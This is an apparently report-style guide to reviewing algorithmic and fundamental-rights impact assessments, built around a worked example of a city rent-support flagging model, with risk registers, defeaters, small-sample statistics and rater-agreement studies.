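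Most of what is public about these reviews comes from OpenAI itself. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would start evaluating its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points to a gap that access alone won't close. The Commission has been able to demand documents and run its own evaluations since August, but companies do not have to disclose, as decisions, what they count as safe or when they chose to stop testing. If these acceptance criteria are unpublished, an outsider cannot tell whether a stage review is strict.

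### One entry in the risk register

After launch, the assessment becomes a working list. The *risk register* records each risk with its rating, safeguard, owner and review date. This is the city's full entry for one of them, on the assumption that it has adopted the package above:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | R4. The city refuses an eligible tenant because of an old payroll record. |
| Scenario | A tenant leaves her second job in March and applies in May. The payroll data still list the job and the model flags her. A caseworker upholds the flag before she sends proof, and she does not appeal. |
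| People affected | Eligible tenants who have recently changed jobs, and their households. |
| Rating before safeguards | Very high for housing assistance. Probably 100 to 500 households a year lose support for good. |
| Safeguards | Tenants get 14 days to send proof, and the letter names the job in question. The daily quota has gone. A second caseworker rereads every refusal, mixed with cleared files, without seeing the first decision. |
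| Residual risk | About 53 households a year, if first readers uphold 10% of wrong flags, second readers catch half of those, and 70% of the rest are never corrected. Nobody has measured these rates in live use. |
| Owner | Head of the rent-support scheme. |
| Accepted by | The council's housing committee, with written advice from the risk officer. |
| Indicators | Wrong refusals caught by second readers each month, results on planted files, and successful appeals. |
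| Threshold | Twelve or more caught in a month, or fewer than two. |
| Action | Caseworkers stop refusing anyone on payroll data alone that day. The head of the scheme reports to the committee within ten working days. |
| Fallback | The city switches off the model, pays applicants and checks files at random. |
| Next review | 1 September, then every three months. |

The residual figure comes from 1,520 × 10% × 50% × 70%. A reader who doubts one of the rates can replace it, and the next review should update the rates using the results from the planted files.

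### Indicators, thresholds and incident reports

An indicator is useful if it would change when a scenario came true. The model's overall accuracy of 90.8% would barely change if every wrong flag fell on people who had just changed jobs. The city therefore chooses an indicator for each scenario. For Denise's late rent, it counts payments that arrive after the rent date. For the neighbour who is afraid to apply, it compares the number of new applications with the same month a year earlier and asks the advice charities what they are hearing.

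Thresholds have to allow for chance. On the register's assumptions, second readers catch about six wrong refusals a month. A threshold of seven would trigger the alarm in more than two months out of five even when nothing was wrong, and people would soon ignore it. Twelve or more in a month should occur by chance only about once in three years.

The lower threshold helps detect second readers who have stopped reading the files. If they catch fewer than two errors in a month, they may have stopped reading, or their colleagues may be making very few errors. The planted files can help distinguish between these explanations. A fall in successful appeals is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the city is making fewer mistakes or that tenants have given up appealing.

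Each threshold needs an action that somebody has already agreed to take, because monitoring alone doesn't stop a problem from growing. The UK toolkit includes a monitoring dashboard and suggests alerts when live results differ from those in testing, procedures for bypassing or switching off the system, and thresholds for using those procedures. It calls a clear response plan an important but often overlooked option.

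Some harms will not appear in any indicator, so staff and outsiders need a way to report harms and near misses. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI says it investigates any failed safeguard, whether or not it caused harm. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The rule is generous about who can raise an incident, but the final decision stays inside the company.

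The law may not fill the gap. The EU code has companies track and report serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the AI Act, but that similar incidents in the future may not be. The city can set itself a wider rule. If a tenants' adviser reports a wrong refusal, the city records it against R4 and looks for others like it, instead of just paying one household and closing the file.

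### Changes that require a new assessment

Some changes are too large to handle by updating the register. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the EU code requires a company to run the full risk process before releasing a model covered by the code's safety chapter, and again before a significant update. The UK toolkit suggests reassessing when the underlying model changes and after each trial release. Both leave room for argument about what counts as significant, and a team in a hurry is likely to use that to avoid reassessing.

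The city lists its triggers by name:

- a new version of the model, or a new score for flagging;
- a new source of payroll or income data;
- a change to the payment rule, the time allowed for proof or the appeals process;
- a request from another department for the names of flagged tenants;
- an AI agent with access to the files;
- a change in the number of caseworkers, or a new target for them.

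Only some of these involve the software. Suppose the council saves money by reducing the number of caseworkers who check flags from two to one. One person can check only 1,000 files a year, so the queue grows by another 1,000 every year. The model and its accuracy haven't changed, so an update rule written only for software would never require a review.

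## Reviewing an assessment for what it leaves out

The city now has a scope statement, scenarios, ratings, safeguards and a risk register, and someone who did not write them has to decide whether they are good enough. This reviewer can check a doubtful figure against its source, but will find it much harder to notice a group of tenants or a payment rule that the assessors never thought about, because nothing in the document points to it. The reviewer therefore has to bring questions from outside the document and be able to insist on answers.

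### What assessors tend to overlook

FRA's interviews show how narrow an organisation's own view can be. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, interviewers spoke to 38 people about AI systems used for asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eleven worked for providers, ten for deployers and five for organisations that were both, and the other 12 were experts. FRA also held interviews and focus groups with 18 members of the public.

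None of the 26 providers and deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks. Some also tested for bias, and awareness of discrimination had grown since FRA's 2020 study. One asylum deployer called it an "unspoken premise" that its system did not compromise people's rights.

The sample was small and unrepresentative, and the AI Act's duties did not yet apply. FRA also interviewed people about their work instead of reading their assessments, so the findings reflect what they had in mind, which may differ from what their organisations wrote down. Still, someone who overlooks a right in a long interview about fundamental rights probably did not cover it well on a form.

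FRA concludes that self-assessment works only alongside independent oversight by bodies with enough staff, money and expertise in rights. That is a recommendation, since the study did not test how well oversight works.

### The reviewer's position

A reviewer who helped write an assessment will probably overlook whatever was left out of it. Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, describe an audio-streaming company where trained representatives helped product teams complete their assessments and also reviewed them. Their help may well have improved the answers, but it left nobody to question what both the representatives and the teams had missed. The city's risk officer has the same problem, having advised on the method. An official who has run a similar scheme in another city would be a better reviewer, as long as the head of the rent scheme does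 not control that person's fee.

The reviewer also needs access to more than the finished report:

- the workshop notes, including scenarios that the group rejected;
- the caseworkers' manual and the letters to tenants;
- the contract and the software company's test results;
- the counts behind each percentage;
- a test account for submitting invented applications.

Outsiders often have to work closely with an organisation to get this kind of access, which can make it awkward to criticise the organisation in public. Young and Kneese (2025) describe this tension in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, drawing on their work at Data & Society, a US research institute. Official rights watchdogs depend less on goodwill because they can request documents under the AI Act and, in some situations, ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests. But FRA's earlier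 research found that some data protection authorities were already struggling to resource their duties.

A reviewer who receives everything the day before launch can do little more than check that each box is filled in. The city should send the reviewer its scope statement as soon as it is written, and the rest while the payment rule can still change.

Article 27 requires deployers to notify the authority of their results, but not to wait for its approval. CECU (2025) calls for FRIAs that can halt a deployment, and for authorities that can review them and act on non-compliance. The city can adopt a version of this by agreeing in advance not to launch until the reviewer's essential questions have answers. The council's housing committee should still decide whether to accept the remaining risk, because voters can remove councillors but not a reviewer.

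### What a checklist can catch

Mantelero's May 2026 advice note has one questionnaire for researchers who apply for EU money and another for the ethics reviewers who judge their proposals. According to Rijo, the reviewers' checklist includes asking for a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) if a proposal lacks one. This check matters because a long data protection assessment can easily make a proposal look complete. The note also gives examples of how AI can affect rights under 35 articles of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and reviewers can use these as prompts. Mantelero accepts that reviewers may judge very similar projects differently.

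FRA proposes four minimum steps for assessors, which work equally well as headings for a review:

1. Describe the system, its purpose, its data, the scale of its use and the human oversight.
2. Identify the people and groups it is likely to affect, including those in vulnerable situations.
3. Assess and reduce the effects on their rights. Always include privacy and data protection, equality, and the right to an effective remedy.
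4. Decide whether the interference with those rights is necessary, and whether the benefits justify the risks, compared with other ways of reaching the same goal.

Article 27 does not require the fourth step.

*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the civil society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, calls the temptation to reduce a FRIA to a simple checklist "strong and inherently dangerous". The European Commission plans to turn its final template into an automated online tool, which should make the form easier to complete but may also add to that temptation. Reviewers will probably see fewer blank boxes, but an official can still enter only "applicants" under the groups affected.

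### A boundary that stops too early

Ashar and colleagues studied 107 assessments of the streaming company's systems for recommendations, personalisation and subscriptions. The template had more than two dozen questions, and the researchers analysed the answers about risks, obstacles and the support that teams wanted. They also interviewed eight employees, including engineers, product leaders and staff who liaised with the central responsibility team.

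The teams found some specific harms. For instance, one model created compilations only for artists with a minimum number of tracks, and a system error could cut off a genuine subscriber. But several systems often determined what a listener saw, and teams did not always understand the whole process. Some teams had inherited old software that few colleagues understood, and others depended on data from a team whose priorities they could not influence.

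The study covers only one company and does not report how many of the 107 assessments had this problem. The assessments did have practical results, such as safety mechanisms and reduced data use, so a narrow assessment can still be useful. But a team can describe its own system carefully and still miss the system's later effects.

FRA found a more serious example in asylum, where one provider's system helped detect security risks. The provider had ruled out any effect on the right to asylum because the system did not influence asylum decisions. A deployer in the same field described its reports to the security authorities as "a one-way ticket". It received no feedback, so it could not know how the reports affected people.

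A narrow description can also take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk rules. Article 6(3) exempts some systems in sensitive areas if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only "a preparatory task". Providers judge this for themselves, and in FRA's interviews, people discussing the same system sometimes disagreed about its classification. Some interviewees thought their systems might not be high-risk because a person made the final decision. The city's rejected scope statement, in which the model "only recommends", relied on the same argument.

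To test a boundary, the reviewer can ask the city to trace one application from submission to payment and give the date of every step. Before launch, the city can use an invented application in a test copy of the system. In the original design, payment would stop on the day an application was flagged, which the reviewer would notice even if the scope statement never mentioned the payment system. In a good answer, the city also names the owner of each step, explains what the boundary leaves out, and identifies who is assessing those parts.

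### Rights that nobody mentions

FRA compared the rights that providers and deployers raised with those their systems could affect. In four areas, they missed the right most closely connected with the service:

| Area | Right that no provider or deployer mentioned |
|---|---|
| Education | Education |
| Employment | Choosing an occupation and engaging in work |
| Law enforcement | The presumption of innocence and the right of defence |
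| Public benefits | Social security and social assistance |

Perhaps people think of their system as helping to deliver that right, and so look for harm elsewhere. Some recognised the harm without naming the right. One public benefits provider mentioned loss of income, and several people in education accepted that their system could misjudge a child's reading. But if nobody connects lost income with the right to assistance, it may be treated as a customer service problem, with a low rating and nobody responsible for it.

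In public benefits, five of the eight providers and deployers raised bias without prompting, and five raised privacy or data protection. A rent-support assessment that covers both well would therefore look normal. The reviewer should ask which right the service exists to deliver and how the system could take it away. For the city, that right is housing assistance, which the Charter protects in the same article as social security.

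A good answer starts there, covers the three subjects FRA would always include, and explains why it leaves out other rights. It does not need a paragraph on every right in the Charter. One expert FRA interviewed uses a model covering 50 rights, but first asks what the system does and where, so that clients can rule out irrelevant rights.

The right to a remedy needs particular care because an organisation can have a complaints procedure that nobody uses. In one education case, the deployer told parents in a letter that the AI's analyses were "completely objective". Parents who believed this would have little reason to question a bad reading score, and any who did question one had no formal complaints procedure to use.

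### Groups hidden by the total

Language came up repeatedly in FRA's interviews. An education deployer acknowledged that its software might underrate children who spoke another language at home, because they might not know certain words or references. Two experts said a system that looks for false complaints to the police could disproportionately affect people with limited language skills. The system analyses reports written by police officers, so a tourist or an immigrant who struggles to explain a theft could appear dishonest.

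The city's assessment gives one wrong-flag rate for all applicants. The reviewer asks for separate figures for people who applied in their second language, and the city provides the numbers in the table, which are invented for this example. The last two rows use the city's estimates from before it added safeguards, and assume that caseworkers uphold 35% of wrong flags on second-language applicants and 10% of those on other applicants.

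| | Second-language applicants | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications without a disqualifying error | 4,800 | 14,400 | 19,200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 608 | 912 | 1,520 |
| Wrong-flag rate | 12.7% | 6.3% | 7.9% |
| Wrongly refused | 213 | 91 | 304 |
| Never corrected (70% of refusals) | 149 | 64 | 213 |

The totals are the same as before. But the model flags second-language applicants at twice the rate of others, so they receive 40% of the wrong flags while filing 25% of these applications. If they also find it harder to send proof, they could suffer 70% of the permanent losses.

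The model also fails the city's acceptance criterion for large groups, which limits a group's wrong-flag rate to 1.5 times the overall rate. The rate for second-language applicants is 1.6 times the overall rate, but nobody had calculated this ratio, so the failure went unnoticed.

The criterion is weaker than it looks because the overall rate includes the group being checked. A group that files a quarter of the applications could have 1.8 times the wrong-flag rate of everyone else and still pass. A group that files half could have three times the rate. The city should compare each group with all other applicants instead.

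These figures do not explain the difference. Payroll records may spell some names differently from the application form, or second-language applicants may change jobs more often, and each cause needs a different fix. To answer well, the city would investigate the cause, say what it will change, and give the counts for flags, refusals and successful appeals. One employment deployer told FRA that "with 10 different other metrics you can tell 10 different stories", so it helps that a reviewer can use the counts to calculate other metrics.

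The city may reasonably reply that it does not record tenants' first languages. Several of FRA's interviewees also needed sensitive data to check for discrimination but did not have it or were unsure how to handle it. One recruitment provider used nationality as an admittedly poor substitute for ethnicity. The city could use the language in which tenants ask for their letters, although this would miss those who receive letters in the main language but struggle to read them. It should also ask the software company, since the AI Act requires providers to give deployers certain information about performance for specific groups.

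Asking can lead to changes. For example, the education deployer had its provider adjust the reading texts and add a way to register children who were learning in a second language.

### No real alternative

The evidence on missing alternatives is less direct, because neither FRA nor Ashar and colleagues counted how often assessors considered them. The streaming company's template suggests how assessors come to overlook them. Of the nine questions the researchers analysed, several ask how to test or improve a system, but none asks whether the company needs it.

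A reviewer can ask for the best option that the city rejected and its expected results, in the same units as those for the chosen option. A good answer includes the number of households delayed, errors found and euros spent under each option, and what new fact would change the decision. "We considered manual checks but they were inefficient" is a poor answer because it includes none of this.

The reviewer should also ask how the model would perform if the city adopted the cheap improvements first. Suppose a clearer question about second jobs prevents half of the 800 disqualifying errors, and the model catches the same share of the remaining errors as before. It would find 240 errors instead of 480, but still wrongly flag 1,520 applications. The share of flags that are correct would fall from 24% to about 14%. The model may then be hard to justify, so the city should try the clearer form before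 buying it.

### People nobody asked

Ashar and colleagues acknowledge that their work was limited in its direct engagement with people who may have experienced specific harms. The 107 assessments drew mainly on the knowledge of people who built the systems. In FRA's interviews on asylum, two deployers said that applicants were not told about an AI system that helped staff find information on their countries of origin, which would leave them unable to comment on it.

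In July 2023, the city council of San José, California, directed staff to find out whether object detection could automate enforcement of a 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle and drove it periodically through one district. Companies used the images to train their software to detect potholes, blocked bike lanes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in.

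The city's digital privacy office worked with Data & Society's AIMLab on an assessment in which community organisations could respond to the pilot and influence its scope. Most of the residents they heard from worked on immigrant rights, while the city itself contacted organisations representing homeless people. Many participants feared that the city would use the technology to penalise people living in vehicles instead of helping them find housing. They wanted to know whether the technology was meant for enforcement, public safety or access to services. They also raised high rents and long waiting lists for shelters, which better software would not fix.

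In 2024, while this work was under way, The Guardian published a front-page story about the pilot, and the public reacted fiercely. The city then dropped lived-in vehicles and encampments from its goals and focused on road safety.

Young and Kneese credit the newspaper with getting the city to act, even though they were involved in the assessment. The assessment may still have affected what the city did next, because residents had identified road safety as a priority during the sessions. One case cannot show how much each contributed, or what the city would have done without the story. It does show that an organisation can consult people properly and still have no obligation to follow their advice.

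For the rent scheme, the reviewer should therefore check what the city changed because of what tenants said. A list of meetings does not show this. The reviewer should look for a record of who took part, what they objected to, what the city did about each objection, and why it rejected any. The breakdown by language also shows whom to invite next. If a tenant cannot understand the city's new letter, her 14 days to send proof will run out, and the records will show only that she did not reply.

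### No scenario for misuse or a failed safeguard

FRA's interviewees relied heavily on human oversight. One person working on a system for social insurance applications acknowledged that a member of staff might just press the button and accept the AI's suggestion. Interviewees also mentioned measures such as staff training, bias tests and better data, but in most cases it was unclear why they had chosen these measures, how well the measures worked or whether anybody had tested them.

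There is less evidence about misuse. The streaming company's nine questions cover errors, worst cases and uneven performance, but none specifically mentions deliberate misuse or a failed safeguard. Other parts of the template may mention them.

One way to find these gaps is to follow an item from document to document. The city's scope statement and its list of reassessment triggers both mention another department asking for flagged names, but nobody has written a scenario in which an official emails the list. If that happened, fraud investigators would have 2,000 names a year, including 1,520 tenants whose applications contained no disqualifying error. A good response to this gap would specify who can export the list, how the city would find out that the list had been shared, and how it would get the names removed from the other department's files.

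The reviewer can pick the most important safeguard and ask what happens if it stops working. Suppose the second reader is ill for three weeks and has no replacement. On the register's assumptions, first readers would refuse about 38 applications in that time, roughly nine of them wrongly. If the refusal letters go out anyway, four or five eligible households will be refused because nobody corrected the first reader's mistake. If the letters wait for a second reading, those households keep their payments, because the city now pays during the check. The manual should therefore require a second reading before any refusal goes out, even if this creates a backlog.

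### Sending the assessment back

Almost any assessment has gaps, and a reviewer who treats them all as urgent will get a longer document and probably a worse one. The gaps that matter most are those that could change the decision or leave somebody without protection. In the rent scheme, the reviewer might return this list:

| Missing | What the city has to provide | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags by language | The cause, a fix and new results that meet the criterion | Before launch |
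| Tenants who cannot understand the letter | A version tested with second-language tenants, and a phone call before any refusal | Before launch |
| A trial of the better form | Errors prevented, and the model's results with the new form | Before the contract |
| Flagged names reaching another department | A scenario, limits on exporting the list and a named owner | Before launch |
| Absence of the second reader | A written rule that refusals wait | Before launch |
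| Effects on landlords' willingness to let | Interviews with landlords and advice charities | First review after launch |

The reviewer states in each request what would settle it, so the city cannot respond with just another paragraph about its commitment to fairness. This also keeps the reviewer from repeatedly making new demands about the same problem.

Young and Kneese recommend that assessors report directly to senior decision-makers, allow time for projects to slow down, and work with journalists or advocacy groups. They also recommend holding sessions in public, with some kept private for the people most at risk. City staff in San José told them that a public assessment, or earlier publication, could have addressed some of the concerns in the newspaper story. The rent scheme's reviewer should send the list to both the housing committee and the head of the scheme, and the city should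 publish the list with the city's replies.

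## Reviewing whether an assessment's claims hold

Suppose the city fills every gap on the reviewer's list, so that the assessment now covers second-language applicants, landlords and the export of flagged names. Its figures could still be wrong, and they are hard to check if the conclusion and the test result are in different sections and nobody has written down why the result supports the conclusion.

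The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board found that many of the Commission's evaluations don't explain their assumptions well enough, according to Regelrådet's *EU conference shows the need to improve quality of evaluations* (2025). Many also rely too much on opinions from small, self-selected samples, or reach conclusions that don't reflect the evidence.

### Rebuilding the argument

Engineers who work on medical devices or self-driving vehicles write an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links a safety claim to the evidence for it. Reviewers then look for *defeaters*, which are facts or conditions that would weaken the claim or make it false. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone "can safely fly in current wind conditions". Unexpected turbulence at higher altitudes would defeat this claim, even if a wind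 reading taken on the ground were accurate.

The reviewer can treat the city's register entry on wrong refusals in the same way. The city claims that, with its safeguards in place, about 53 eligible households a year will permanently lose their support. It calculates this as 1,520 × 10% × 50% × 70%, and each number is a separate claim. The evidence below is invented, like the rest of the example.

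| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrongly flags 1,520 tenants a year. | A test on last year's applications | Next year's applicants will be similar. | A large employer closes, and many more tenants have old jobs in the payroll data. |
| First readers uphold 10% of these flags. | A pilot in which they upheld 20%, before the city dropped the quota | Dropping the quota halves their mistakes. | They mostly refuse tenants who haven't replied, with or without a quota. |
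| Second readers catch half of the mistakes. | None | They judge each file afresh. | They see the same undated payroll record. |
| 70% of the remaining refusals stand. | Last year's appeals | Wrongly refused tenants appeal as often as others. | Tenants who couldn't follow the first letter don't appeal either. |

Writing the argument out also shows that the register entry covers refusals caused by old payroll records, but its calculation starts with all 1,520 wrong flags, whatever their cause. The city has to widen the entry or count only the flags that old records cause.

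Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, including the reason for raising it, its assumptions, its severity, the conditions in which it applies and whether anyone has resolved it. The criteria also push reviewers to replace a vague objection, such as "the pilot may be unreliable", with one the city can answer, such as "the pilot took place under the old quota, so it cannot show what happens without one". The researchers also recommend keeping rejected arguments so that the next reviewer can see why they were rejected. They have tried their cards for documenting defeaters on only two case studies, which shows that people can fill them in but not that the cards improve reviews.

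An unresolved defeater does not necessarily invalidate an assessment. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters for an AI safety case, some still unresolved, and warns readers not to take their presence as evidence that the case will fail. The reviewer has to determine which defeaters could change the decision.

### The test and its sample

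A test result is useful only if the test resembled real use. The city's caseworkers knew they were in a pilot and that somebody would check their decisions, so they may have been more careful than usual.

The West Midlands Police Ethics Committee (2023), which advises an English police force on its data projects, found problems in the analysis of a trial of patrols in violent-crime hotspots. The analysis left out some data, particularly on the night-time economy, and looked for displaced crime only a short distance away. It could have missed violence near nightclubs, or violence that had moved a few streets further. The trial had also compared each area only with itself. The committee asked for further results that included the missing violence data, checked a longer distance and used separate comparison areas.

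The next thing to check is the sample size. In the city's pilot, caseworkers looked at 25 files from eligible tenants whom the model had wrongly flagged, and upheld five of the flags. That 20% rate is exactly what the city had guessed, so officials could easily take it as confirmation.

A sample of 25 files leaves the true rate uncertain, so the reviewer works out which rates could plausibly have produced this result. If the true rate were about 7%, caseworkers would uphold five or more flags only 2.5% of the time. If it were about 41%, they would uphold five or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 7% to 41%. With the other figures unchanged, the estimate of 213 households before safeguards becomes a range of roughly 73 to 433.

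Someone using the usual textbook formula in a spreadsheet would probably get a different range, because that formula relies on an approximation that works best for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated AI evaluations and found that its ranges were usually much too narrow for small samples. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian method, and consider the exact method used above too cautious.

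| Method | Upheld rate | Households losing support for good |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook formula | 4% to 36% | 46 to 380 |
| Wilson interval | 9% to 39% | 94 to 416 |
| Exact interval | 7% to 41% | 73 to 433 |

For the city, the choice between the last two hardly matters, because with either one it can't tell whether it has a moderate problem or a very large one. All three ranges also treat the 25 files as independent. If one hurried caseworker upheld all five flags, the pilot mostly measured that caseworker's judgment. Bowyer and colleagues found that ignoring such clusters makes the ranges even less reliable.

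Reviewers will often have to do these calculations themselves. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks reported any statistics.

### When a pilot finds no failures

When a pilot records no failures, the textbook formula gives a range from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the system can't fail. Medical researchers use the *rule of three* instead. If nothing went wrong in *n* cases, the upper 95% limit for the true failure rate is about 3/*n*.

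The rule generalises the calculation behind the city's 60-file test. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives *p* very close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other confidence levels.

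A pilot of 40 files with no wrong refusals would therefore be compatible with a wrong-refusal rate of up to 7.5%, or about 80 households a year permanently losing support. With 60 files, the limit is 5%.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. Second-language applicants receive 40% of the wrong flags, so a representative test would include 24 of their files. Even if caseworkers got all 24 right, their true error rate for this group could be as high as about 12%.

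When someone reports that nothing went wrong, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking how thoroughly they looked, how many people they followed, and for how long. If the city ran a four-week pilot and reported no successful appeals, the reviewer should ask how long appeals take. Tenants have 14 days just to send proof, so the pilot might have ended before anyone could win an appeal.

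### Who chose the metric

The city's acceptance criterion limits wrong refusals to fewer than 5% of the eligible tenants whom the model flags. At 5%, the city would wrongly refuse 76 households a year. If it also correctly refused all 480 applicants with disqualifying errors, almost one in seven refusals would be wrong. A tenants' adviser might well have based the criterion on the share of refusals that are wrong. The reviewer should ask who picked the metric, what else they considered, and whether anyone's performance review depends on it.

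The West Midlands committee raised a similar point about a project on police officers' "visibility". It wanted the force to define the term more precisely before building a model, and to consult staff widely, particularly because the force proposed to link the data to performance management.

The reviewer should also check whether a person or an AI model did the scoring. Suppose the city uses a language model to score 1,000 letters to tenants for clarity, and the model's scores closely match human scores on a small sample. Arawjo's simulations suggest that this match is not enough, because for many numeric measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". For example, if the model consistently scores longer letters too high, a longer template could appear clearer when it isn't. Arawjo recommends using the human scores to estimate the model's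 bias and correct for it, and built software that reports statistics only when there are at least 15 human scores.

### Whether a second assessor would agree

A rating such as "high" can depend on who gives it. Johnson and Heidari (2023) raised this concern about impact assessment templates in an early study, *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*. In March 2023, they gave 38 university students 80 minutes to work in small teams on templates from Microsoft, the Canadian government or the US CIO Council. The students played a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a user representative. Half the teams assessed an imaginary video chatbot for general use, and the others assessed one that interviewed job applicants.

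Filling in the template changed which value, such as fairness or safety, half of the students picked as the most urgent. Of the 19 whose level of concern about generative AI changed, 15 became more concerned. But which template they used also affected their concerns. Five students who used Microsoft's form, which specifically asked about stereotyping, newly listed it as a top concern, and nobody who used another form did.

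Students complained that terms were vague and that answers could "vary a lot depending on who fills out" the form. Some who used Canada's questionnaire didn't understand how it produced its scores. One noticed that it gave credit for having a procedure without specifying what the procedure should contain.

Johnson and Heidari had no group that discussed the products without a template, so discussion alone might have caused some of the changes. They also didn't measure whether teams with the same template and product gave the same answers. The study is therefore better evidence that a template shapes people's concerns than that ratings are inconsistent.

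Newer studies have measured agreement directly, with very different results. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score 60% of the time and were within one level of each other 96.7% of the time, but random scoring would put them within one level 62.5% of the time. For *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts judged 75 skills for AI agents that do medical research. They gave the same verdict on only 28 and differed by two or more ranks on 19.

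In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated responses from mental health AI and agreed little on the two ratings that matter most in a risk assessment, the likelihood and severity of harm. On a scale where 1 means perfect reliability, a single expert's ratings scored 0.161 for likelihood and 0.186 for severity. The experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes items. They had different views of what AI should do in mental health care, so more training on the rating form might not have helped much, and averaging their ratings would have hidden the disagreement.

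Raters can do much better with narrower questions. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents, eight people applied a fixed rubric after two practice examples. A formula converted their detailed answers into severity bands, so they never chose a band themselves. The results matched the original band in 111 of 120 ratings. This method makes ratings more consistent, but if the formula is poor, everyone could still get the same wrong band.

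Discussion also helps reviewers agree. *ROBoto2* (2025) describes two reviewers who judged the risk of bias in 20 clinical trials. One was consistently more cautious, but they agreed on everything after they met and reread the guidance. Their agreement doesn't show that either would reach the same ratings alone next time.

For the rent scheme, the reviewer can give a second assessor the evidence without the city's ratings, then compare the two sets of ratings. The city should decide beforehand what counts as agreement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, required at least 90% of the ratings of vulnerability and responsibility to be within one point of the median, and more than 60% exactly on it. For severity, the researchers asked each expert to spread probabilities over five categories. This is worth copying because a single rating of "high"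 doesn't show whether an assessor is certain or torn between "medium" and "very high".

### Safeguards that exist only on paper

The two assessors who scored security controls disagreed mostly when a document described a control but contained no separate item to inspect. Ambiguous cases got the lower score in the end. The reviewer can apply this rule to the city's second reader. The safeguard should get no credit until somebody holds the post and has reread some files. Without that credit, the register's estimate doubles from 53 households to 106.

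A safeguard can also exist but have no record of doing the job the assessment gives it. West Midlands Police had a tool to estimate which stalking and harassment offenders might cause serious harm. The ethics committee worried about the tool's accuracy, particularly the assumption that a Stalking Triage Clinic would consistently spot its mistakes. A reviewer would want to know how many deliberately planted mistakes the clinic had caught.

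Several safeguards may also depend on the same assumption. One defeater listed in the AI safety case mentioned earlier is that two claims rely on the same evaluation method. In the rent scheme, both readers look at the same payroll record. If the record's date is missing from the screen, the second reader may repeat the first reader's mistake. If second readers then catch only 10% of mistakes instead of half, the number of households that permanently lose support rises from 53 to 96.

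### The number that decides the result

The reviewer now changes one figure at a time in the city's calculation, using a range that the evidence cannot rule out:

| Figure | City's estimate | Range tried | Households losing support for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags upheld by first readers | 10% | 5% to 20% | 27 to 106 |
| Mistakes caught by second readers | 50% | 80% to 20% | 21 to 85 |
| Remaining refusals never corrected | 70% | 50% to 90% | 38 to 68 |

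The first two figures matter most, and together they determine whether the system meets the city's criterion of wrongly refusing fewer than 5% of these tenants. If first readers uphold 10% of wrong flags and second readers catch half of those errors, the city wrongly refuses exactly 5%, so by its own estimate it would narrowly miss this limit.

The planned test makes this worse, because it allows no wrong refusals in 60 files. If the city's 5% estimate is right, the system has a 4.6% chance of passing. Even if the true rate were half that, it would pass only about 22% of the time. A larger test could use 400 files and allow up to 12 wrong refusals. A system with a 5% rate would still pass less than 5% of the time, but one with a 2.5% rate would pass about four times out of five. At four files a day, the larger test would take 100 days of first readers' time, plus the second readers' time.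 The housing committee has to decide whether it is worth that time.

The 5% limit needs a reason too. Another defeater listed in the AI safety case is that nobody had explained where the target of 1 in 10,000 came from. If the city chose 5% because it sounded strict, passing the test would not show that the risk is tolerable.

Finally, the reviewer assumes that the estimate is wrong and checks whether monitoring would reveal the error. Suppose first readers uphold 20% of wrong flags and second readers catch only 20% of those mistakes. About 170 households a year would permanently lose their support, more than three times the estimate. The city's alarm goes off when second readers catch twelve or more mistakes in a month, or fewer than two. They would still catch about five, close to the six the city expects, so the alarm would usually not go off. Planted files would reveal the problem, because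 the readers would wrongly refuse about ten out of 60 instead of three. The register lists planted files as an indicator but sets no threshold for them, and the city can easily add one.

### Paying outsiders to check

One reviewer may not have the time or skills to test everything. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes an assurance process for outside specialists. The paper treats an audit as a check on outcomes, usually after launch, whereas assurance also covers how the system is built. Assessors ideally repeat the process after each stage of development.

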